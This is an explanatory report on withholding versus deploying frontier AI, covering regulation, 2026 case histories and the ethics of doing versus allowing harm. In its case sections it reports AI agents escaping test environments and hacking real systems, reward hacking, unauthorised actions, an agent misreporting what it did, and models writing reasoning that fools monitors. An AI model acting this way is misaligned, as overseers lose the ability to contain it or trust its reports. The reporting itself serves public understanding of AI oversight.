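# Withholding or Deploying Advanced AI: When Holding Back Is Itself a Choice

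## What is being decided when an advanced AI system is held back?

The companies that build advanced AI systems, and the governments that oversee them, can hold a system back for a time or for good. They may decline to build it, use it only inside the company, offer it to a few customers, delay its launch or take it off the market. The dispute mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produce. To make one, a company first runs a learning procedure over vast amounts of text and other data until the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, give it useful abilities. The first and usually largest part of this training is pretraining, which is followed by further training, testing and launch.

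The case for restraint starts with the harm a capable model could do. Someone could use it to break into computer networks or help design a biological weapon, and a model can also take harmful actions that no user asked for. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that in the summer of 2026 models from several leading companies escaped their internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real-world systems. But the same skills are worth having. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software is as useful to an engineer trying to repair it as to a thief, and the engineer can't use a model that is withheld. So restraint protects people from some harms, but it may leave the same people or others exposed to harms the model could have helped prevent.

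In this report, "withholding" means keeping an existing system from some or all users. A "pause" means stopping training, testing or release with the intention of resuming.

### Where a system can be held back

A developer can hold back before a system exists by delaying training. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model until January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Delaying training makes sense if training and testing are themselves dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. These terms come from the April 2025 version,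 which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

For now, the developer usually decides alone whether to train a system, but some proposals would change that. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a government order to temporarily stop improving frontier capabilities, including those of models that only the developer uses. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants regulators to have the power to block training, in-house use or commercial release where they find the risk unacceptable.

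The company that develops a model tends to be its first user, so a model that outsiders think of as unreleased may have been in use for some time. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. It distinguishes this from development because the system is already doing useful work, such as writing code or analysing experiments for the next model. The 2026 update of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that companies appear to have used internally before the public could use them.

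Kwon and Casper point out that the versions of a model that companies use in-house often have weaker safeguards, and that some comply with any request. These versions may also have access that no customer would get, such as the ability to read the company's code or launch training runs. Companies use these models to build their successors, so withholding the best model from customers while researchers still work with it slows a company's products more than its AI development. Developers can limit internal use too. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed "full internal deployment" of one frontier model and limited its use while testing continued.

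Regulators have less control over AI systems that companies use only internally. Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules enacted or proposed in 2025. The European Union's AI Act seems to apply once a company puts a system into service for its own use. Laws in California and New York mention internal use explicitly, but key duties depend on the word "extensively", which neither law defines. A US federal bill would apply enforcement only to external release. In all four cases, the regulator has no independent way to find out which internal systems exist, so an official could have the authority to intervene without ever learning that there was a decision to make.

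The next decision comes before limited access, when the developer chooses who will get the system. In June 2026 Anthropic opened one new model, Claude Fable 5, to all users and restricted another, Claude Mythos 5, to the partners in a programme named Glasswing, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In a staged release, a developer gives access to successively larger groups, with checks between the stages. By choosing the groups, the developer also chooses who benefits first and who waits.

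General release opens a model to anyone willing to sign up or pay, and it is what most people mean by an AI launch. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed some launches because its misuse classifiers, programs that screen for harmful use, fell short of the standard that more capable models require. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The people who bear the commercial cost of a delay therefore also judge whether it is necessary. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues for giving government the power to stop or discourage the launch of models that carry a serious risk of catastrophe.

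Finally, someone can withdraw a model after its release. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign staff. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It restored customer access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Unlike the earlier kinds of restraint, withdrawal affects people who have already built their work around the model. It is also possible only while the developer controls the machines that run the model. If a company has published the weights, anyone may have kept a copy, and an order cannot recover those copies.

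A group of states can share the power to withdraw an AI model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting for the EU's 27 member states, may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The United States and China are far from any such arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, but so far he can point only to an incident hotline and some encouragement of further cooperation.

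### Omission, intervention and default

An omission is a failure to do something one could have done, such as not releasing a finished model. An intervention is an act that changes what would otherwise have happened. The default is what happens if a given decision-maker does nothing further. Whether releasing an AI system is an act and withholding it an omission depends on who is deciding.

A hypothetical company, Larch, has finished a model that reads chest scans better than most radiologists. The model is also good at finding ways into hospital networks, and Larch's safety team wants three more months to deal with that. If nobody at Larch does anything, the model stays on the company's servers, so withholding it is an omission and releasing it is an intervention. Patients whose tumours the model would have caught during those three months lose out because Larch did not release it.

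The same outcome can come from one party's act and another's inaction. In the country where Larch and five competitors work, the companies will launch their models sooner or later if the government does nothing. For the government, a ban is therefore an act, and letting the industry continue is an omission. If it bans such models, the same patients go without the same scans, this time because of something the government did. If it stays out and a criminal uses Larch's model to shut down a hospital, the harm follows from Larch's act and the government's omission, as well as from the act of the criminal, whose share of the blame is clearest.

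The default can also change while the decision-maker stays the same. Once Larch has launched the model, doing nothing leaves it in use, and withdrawing it is the act. If engineers have instead scheduled an automatic launch for 1 March, Larch has to act to stop it, even though the model and the patients are the same as before. Deliberation doesn't change whether withholding counts as an act or an omission. If Larch's board debates for a week and votes to withhold the model, the vote is an act, but its result for patients is still that the model isn't released.

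People who write rules often deliberately choose a default, which determines what happens when everyone else is slow or undecided. In practice, that may be most of the time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal for mandatory testing by a federal body before release. The tester could not block a launch, and the developer could go ahead if the tester missed its deadline, so testing would be mandatory only to the extent that the tester had enough staff to keep up. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* contains a proposal with the opposite default for certain government uses of AI. Congress would prohibit these uses in general, and the president would need a new law for each exception, so a deadlocked Congress would keep a system out of use, however valuable it might be.

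Companies write defaults for themselves as well. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first safety policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has the company publish reports with its reasoning on whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. It commits to its stricter, industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Whether the company stops now depends much more on somebody judging that the risks outweigh the benefits than it did under the first policy.

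### Consequences, responsibility and weight

People who argue about a withheld model often treat three questions as one: whether holding it back has consequences, whether the decision-maker is responsible for them, and whether they outweigh the consequences of deploying it. A person can answer yes to the first and no to either of the others without contradiction.

The consequences of deploying or withholding a system depend on what would have happened had the decision gone the other way. If a competitor launches an equally good scan reader two weeks after Larch decides to wait, and hospitals can switch to it at once, the three-month hold delays patients' access by about two weeks. If nobody else has one, the delay is the full three months. The danger that holding back prevents depends on the same comparison. When Anthropic objected to the order of June 2026, it argued that the capability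 at issue was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If that is right, the suspension took a product from every customer while denying attackers very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that argument, and the government gave no specific details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders are poorly placed to judge.

Once the consequences are clear, there is still the question of whether Larch must answer for them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Amodei's view that AI developers should bear responsibility for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care. Under such a rule, Larch might well be liable for the attack on the hospital if it had launched its system carelessly. The patient whose tumour went unseen would have a much weaker claim, because Larch did not cause the tumour. Philosophers have long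 disagreed about whether moral responsibility is limited in the same way. But even if Larch is answerable for the missed tumours, it may not have decided wrongly, since it may have had to accept that harm to avoid a worse one.

Deciding whether to hold back an advanced AI system means weighing the benefits lost and harms not prevented during a delay against the dangers of going ahead. For the most advanced systems, some people include existential risk among those dangers: a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. How the two sides compare depends partly on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count, so a year's delay to a cure weighs heavily because some of those people will die during it. Extinction counts too, because it would kill everyone now alive. On an impersonal view, the interests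 of people who may or may not come to exist also count. Extinction would prevent all later generations, so on this view even a small reduction in its probability could justify a long wait.

These questions are easy to confuse. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. The first reason concerns the counterfactual, and it has force only if those states would carry on during a pause. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its policy, which says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. Neither argument counts against a pause that everyone joined. Amodei's other two reasons belong to the weighing, and they would bear on a universal pause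 too. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, and wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. The answer would show how far Amodei's opposition to a pause depends on what rivals would do.

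## What have AI developers held back, and what followed?

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's GPT-2 was the first well-known case of an AI company holding back a language model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model, which could continue almost any text a user typed, but published only a small version with about 124 million weights. It withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion, because people might use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or produce spam in bulk. OpenAI called the decision an experiment. It released two middle-sized versions in May and August and the full model in November. Until then, its own researchers had the full model, and a few outside partners studied how people might misuse it.

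In a follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found the model's texts, and the full version scored about 6.9 out of 10, only slightly above the next largest version's 6.7. OpenAI had also built a program that recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

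The staging may have had little to do with this quiet outcome. In August 2019 two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone could therefore download a similar model during the last few months of the delay, yet in November OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse. Either the danger was smaller than OpenAI had feared or would-be abusers had not yet misused the model. The delay kept the full model from other researchers for up to nine months, and it gave OpenAI and its partners time to study misuse before release.

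### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its model Claude, which the US military was already running on classified networks. The Department of Defense wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. It argued that today's models weren't reliable enough for these weapons and that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

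In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could spy on or sabotage the United States. Anthropic said it had declined to provide a service, but the government treated that refusal as a threat to national security and imposed a penalty normally associated with hostile acts.

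Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation under a different law. OpenAI had announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break, so the military didn't have to go without AI, though OpenAI said its terms contained similar limits. Anthropic lost a customer over its refusal, but it is much less certain that the refusal prevented any particular use of AI.

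### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It said the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws made doing so too dangerous. Instead, it gave access to partners in its Glasswing programme so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool.

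Such a head start depends on keeping everyone else out. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a group on the chat service Discord gained access to the model on the first day. The article is hostile to Anthropic, and access alone doesn't show that the group did any damage, but it does suggest that a list of approved users won't limit access without good security.

The public got a model of the same class, Fable 5, about two months later, on 9 June. Amodei has claimed that by holding back its Mythos models Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Freedom Bunker, which cites Reuters. He has an interest in presenting the company's restraint as a sacrifice. Still, his claim somewhat fits Anthropic's argument against the government's order later in June, when the company said the capability that worried the government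 was widely available from other models. If the same was true of the capabilities that had made Mythos Preview seem dangerous, rivals had caught up within weeks, and both the commercial lead and the defenders' head start were short.

That order came three days after Fable 5 went on sale, and customers then went without the model for 19 days. The government's letter was so vague that outsiders can't tell what fault Anthropic was supposed to fix, or whether those 19 days made anyone safer. In 2019, OpenAI had at least named the misuse it feared and published what it found.

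### The training pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then revealed it had also paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks. Two incidents had prompted Anthropic's pause. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test at the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to Freedom Bunker, the institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, across 10 of 122 test runs.

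Both companies traced the problem partly to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries many approaches to a task and receives a reward for success. A model can learn to get the reward in ways its trainers didn't intend, such as cheating on a test or breaking into systems to get a good score, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 kept assuming it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

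The companies used the time to add controls. OpenAI brought in monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and stop the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and calls in a human.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing". Later events at OpenAI support his view. An internal research model got past the barriers meant to isolate it from the network, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). The company now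 requires frontier training environments to have no internet connection, and it assesses risks at several stages of development.

OpenAI had announced its first pause only about a month before the second began, so the controls it added in August apparently weren't enough to contain every model. Neither pause took an existing product away from customers. Any harm to the public comes from later models arriving late, and with pauses of two weeks and 11 days, that delay is probably short.

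### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, the public learned that OpenAI had also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. The model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised, and there were doubts about whether it accurately reported what it had done.

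The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* explains why these two faults are serious in an agent. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford says that a goal doesn't give a system permission to do anything that might help achieve it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, adds that an accurate report must include the actions the agent failed to complete. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a shared folder. If the agent also deletes a colleague's files but reports only the tidying, the user won't know there is anything to undo.

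Baronchelli thinks it peculiar that people debate the decision, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is fair in that both products are faulty. But a carmaker can usually say how often the brakes fail, and Baronchelli himself notes that nobody can tell from the information OpenAI released how likely this model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore can't compare the danger with what users lost by waiting.

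Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the halt in November as a postponement that gave it more time to meet its own safety criteria. By then it had already released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use on 17 November, 50 days after news of the halt. It is less clear whether OpenAI had fixed the fault or only trained the model to do better on the tests that revealed it. Barez had warned in September that good results on the original tests don't show that an improvement holds elsewhere. He and Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield, also quoted in the same round-up, both wanted someone other than the company to check. Newman-Griffis also argued that slowing down wasn't the point, since the industry needs enforceable rules led by governments.

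### Unreleased models at work

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that when Amodei called for slower AI development in September, Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, said research was unlikely to slow but firms could withhold new capabilities from the public. Two months later, Axios published an inside account of research continuing while new capabilities are withheld.

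The Axios report of 24 November draws on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. It describes unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale, which staff found difficult and at times impossible to control in tests. According to Daily Sabah, some insiders think the companies can fix the problem, some want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others want training to stop. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise under discussion that would offer the models only for limited purposes, such as business, science and mathematics.

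The public can still benefit from a model that its developer withholds. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used a research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Volunteers who maintain proof-checking software said they had verified it. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Anyone can read the Riemann proof, but Anthropic decides which problems its model works on, and a mathematician elsewhere with a different problem has to wait.

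Unreleased models can also cause harm. The Business Today summary notes that Axios connects them to major safety incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. The models in that attack broke out of an OpenAI test while no customer was using them, so a ban on public release would not have prevented it. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

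One reason is that companies' usual way of monitoring a model may be failing. Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026), a detailed Ukrainian rendering of the report, explains that researchers have relied on models to write out their reasoning before they act, so that a person or another program can spot plans to break the rules. Some of the newest models reportedly leave out steps, or write explanations that satisfy the monitor but don't reflect how they reached the answer. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, as models improve, passing many tests becomes weaker evidence that they are safe.

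The employees in these accounts are anonymous, and those who are alarmed may be more willing to talk to a reporter than those who aren't. Neither company has announced that it will keep its whole next generation in-house. But some of the main claims don't depend on the anonymous sources. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked Hugging Face, both companies had disclosed training pauses months earlier, and both told Axios that safety work could slow their releases.

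### Amodei's argument for a slower pace

Amodei's two essays are the fullest public defence of restraint by anyone who runs a frontier company. He acknowledges that holding back can do harm. In the first essay, he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still argues for a slower pace, though on that estimate it means some people will die who would otherwise have lived.

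In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been progressing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He fears this recursive self-improvement could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. It did little economic damage, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because similar incidents had happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic, he thinks every frontier company should act as if it had been responsible for the attack.

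When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Current models do show the faults that matter, and he believes that spending an extra year or two on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

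"Pacing", his word for what he wants, doesn't mean an end to training. Companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, and report incidents.
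- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They may need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The others could begin before any law passes, since Amodei argues that companies should set voluntary standards while legislators work. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to keep advanced chips from China and protect American models against theft, so that China doesn't take the lead if development slows.

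Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators on similar terms. The US and Chinese governments, whose help Amodei most needed, were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins" and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

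In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei explains why he thinks a company that fears AI should build it. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers work, and that a careful company can also change how others behave. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It works best if the careful company is in the lead, but he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

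Altman's promise on evaluators is a fair example of the effect Amodei hopes for. Zvi, a critic of the strategy, accepts that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards better safety practices, but argues that it also draws them into a race towards AI that far surpasses humans. He doubts that this is a good bargain, because better practices don't make up for the second race if even the best of them are inadequate. Zvi also reports that the evaluators haven't received the full access the companies promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

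### What Anthropic delayed, and the law it wants

The second essay also described Anthropic's own delays. The company had postponed pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to allow time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its behaviour. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general releases of new ones until it gets better at detecting misuse, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* and Freedom Bunker report.

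Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow. Mathur reports that those moving include senior technical leaders, and that many of the first group had worked on training methods. Reassigning these people may slow work on the next model more than the dates alone suggest.

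*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a field where leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". There is some independent support for this from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to WPXI, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work brings about as much improvement as twelve weeks did the year before. But six weeks is about a ninth of a year, and Amodei's case for slowing down rested on gaining a year or two.

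In late October, a month before the essay, Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had postponed pretraining to protect its weights. Some observers suspect that the company simply missed its schedule and called the result restraint. The disclosure is evidence against the crudest version of that suspicion, since companies can face legal consequences for misleading investors, but it is still Anthropic's own account and can't rule out mixed motives. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, even though Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to launches, a phrase quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A single day's share price can move for many reasons.

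Customers hadn't lost much by then. Anthropic had launched its most powerful models so far, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, though only approved organisations could use Mythos. A pause on general releases takes longer to hurt customers if it begins after such a launch than if it begins just before.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait. For two weeks after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making future models more capable, though safety research may go ahead. Amodei admits that this is much less than he asks of the law. He presents all these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so Anthropic can drop them, much as it had earlier loosened its promise to pause. The legislation he proposes would apply only to frontier companies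 and has five parts:

- A company would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever it begins training or internal use, as well as before launch, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block a model they found unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would admit evaluators with access like an employee's, as banks do with some of their supervisors.
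- A company could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend this wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- An agency would set capability thresholds and could block the training or deployment of models that crossed one without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period slows the feedback loop in which each new model helps build the next. If a company uses each model for this work immediately, every improvement speeds up the next, and humans have little time to study a model before it shapes its successor. If a company finished two such models in a year and waited 90 days after each, its capability researchers would spend about half the year without the newest model, though they could still use the previous one. Development would slow by much less than half, by an amount that depends on how much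 better the new model is than the old.

The fifth part could slow development much more or hardly at all, depending almost entirely on where the agency sets the capability thresholds. Amodei prefers such thresholds to limits on computing power, but he proposes no values for them.

Other parts of the proposal would leave more power outside the companies. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that complied with the federal rules would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that ignored the standards could endanger the public. He compares the rules he wants to those for aircraft and medicines.

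Some critics think this is far too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and Casar responded to the essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, has the opposite concern. He says that Amodei worries at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. The argument about competition is weaker because Amodei's rules would exempt smaller firms until they reached the frontier.

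Zvi supports much of the proposal but suspects that a determined company could easily get around it. He argues that risk reports are useful when their authors want them to be, and says Anthropic itself wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law and kept another for its real policy. METR's November review suggests a similar weakness. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic invited the reviewers in, then redacted most of the evidence they considered most informative. Diario TI attributes the redactions to commercial reasons.

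Anthropic's lobbying has also differed from the essay. A draft bill from the company, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws, but Amodei wrote in the essay a month later that states should be free to go further. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that Anthropic's lobbyists were aiming for minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive wrote. Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own plan for limiting the most powerful AI. The plan relies on standards that the companies would agree among themselves and gives government no specific role.

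## When is someone responsible for the harm that holding back allows?

Amodei accepts that a slower pace means some people will die of diseases that AI might have cured in time. Whether a developer who holds back is responsible for those deaths depends partly on an old dispute in moral philosophy. Most people think that pushing someone into a river is worse than walking past someone who is drowning in it. This judgement reflects the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The doctrine doesn't excuse every harm we allow. For example, someone who could save a drowning child by throwing a rope, and doesn't bother, is very much to blame.

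In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard (2024) illustrates the doctrine with two versions of a mountain rescue. In the first, you are driving two badly injured men to hospital when you see a third, Charlie, stuck in the path of a rolling boulder. If you stop for him, the other two will die, so it seems permissible to drive on. In the second, the boulder is blocking your road, and you can only reach the hospital in time by pushing it down the hill onto Charlie. Two men live and one dies in both versions, but pushing the boulder seems wrong.

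If Larch, the company with the scan reader, holds its model back, Larch looks more like the driver who passes Charlie than the one who pushes the boulder. But philosophers disagree about what distinguishes the two drivers, and some think the difference doesn't matter morally.

### Foot and Quinn's defence of the distinction

The modern debate began with Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot compared two people who can each save five lives by causing one death. The driver of a runaway tram can steer it away from five workmen and onto a track with only one. A judge can save five hostages from a mob by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people think the driver should steer and the judge should refuse.

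A traditional explanation is that the judge aims at a death, while the driver only foresees one. Foot thought it mattered more that our negative duties not to injure people are generally stricter than our positive duties to help them. The driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as he can. The judge would have to injure one man to help five. To show that intention isn't what matters most, Foot imagined a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. Nobody aims at the sixth patient's death, yet making the gas seems wrong.

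Under Foot's test for telling doing from allowing, a person does harm by starting the chain of events that leads to it or, as she added later, by keeping that chain going when it would otherwise have stopped. A person allows harm by failing to stop a chain that is already under way, or by removing an obstacle that was holding it back, which Foot called enabling. Her distinction therefore differs from the one between acts and omissions. Pulling a plug is an act that allows water to flow, while an actor who stays at home spoils the play by an omission, rather than allowing someone else to spoil it. On this test, Larch allows its patients' deaths because it didn't start their cancer.

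The phrase "already under way" does not seem to fit every case of allowing harm. Warren Quinn imagined a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace but one day rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour freezes to death. The man has let him die, but it seems odd to say that the neighbour was in danger before the man left. Woollard replies that the test is whether the chain of events is suitably independent of the agent, whenever it begins. She admits that Foot's account is incomplete until someone explains what that independence is.

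Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, proposed a different test, based on a person's most direct contribution to the harm. The person does harm if that contribution is an action, and allows harm if it is a failure to act. The driver who passes Charlie is doing something, but his driving matters to Charlie only because it explains why he didn't stop, so his most direct contribution is the failure to help. Woollard objects that Quinn never explains what makes something an action.

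Quinn also tried to explain why the distinction should matter. He argued that if other people were allowed to injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose, your body would belong to the community, to be used however did the most good. For it to be yours, your say over what happens to it must sometimes outweigh the greater needs of others. This argument also matters when the harm is only a risk.

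### Rachels, Kagan and Bennett's objections

In 1975, James Rachels challenged the moral distinction between killing and letting die with a pair of cases that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* retells. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones behaved no better than Smith, so killing can't be worse in itself than letting die. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, he argued that people who could give to famine relief and don't are letting others die, and that this is just as bad as killing them.

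If Rachels is right, Larch can't defend itself by saying that it didn't cause the tumours. It could still say that launching the model would probably have killed more people than waiting, because under his argument it still matters how many people would die and how likely that is.

Quinn responded to the bathtub cases by arguing that the doctrine concerns what it takes to justify a harm. Smith and Jones have no justification, so they can be equally wicked even if killing normally needs a stronger justification than letting someone die. In his analogy, your right to keep the police out of your home is easier to override than your right to keep out an ordinary citizen, but it is at least as bad when the police break in without justification. Unlike Smith and Jones, an AI developer that delays a launch to prevent attacks does offer a justification, so the dispute is about how strong it has to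 be.

Shelly Kagan also rejects the distinction, but he doesn't think Rachels' argument proves the point, because a factor can matter in some cases without making the same difference in every pair. He objects instead that no test both matches our judgements and identifies something morally important. Under one test he considers, an agent does harm if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. This works for the swimmer you fail to rescue, who would have drowned without you. But suppose a king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance and starves. Had the king never existed, the brother would have had the throne and plenty to eat. By this test the king does harm, although he has plainly let his brother die.

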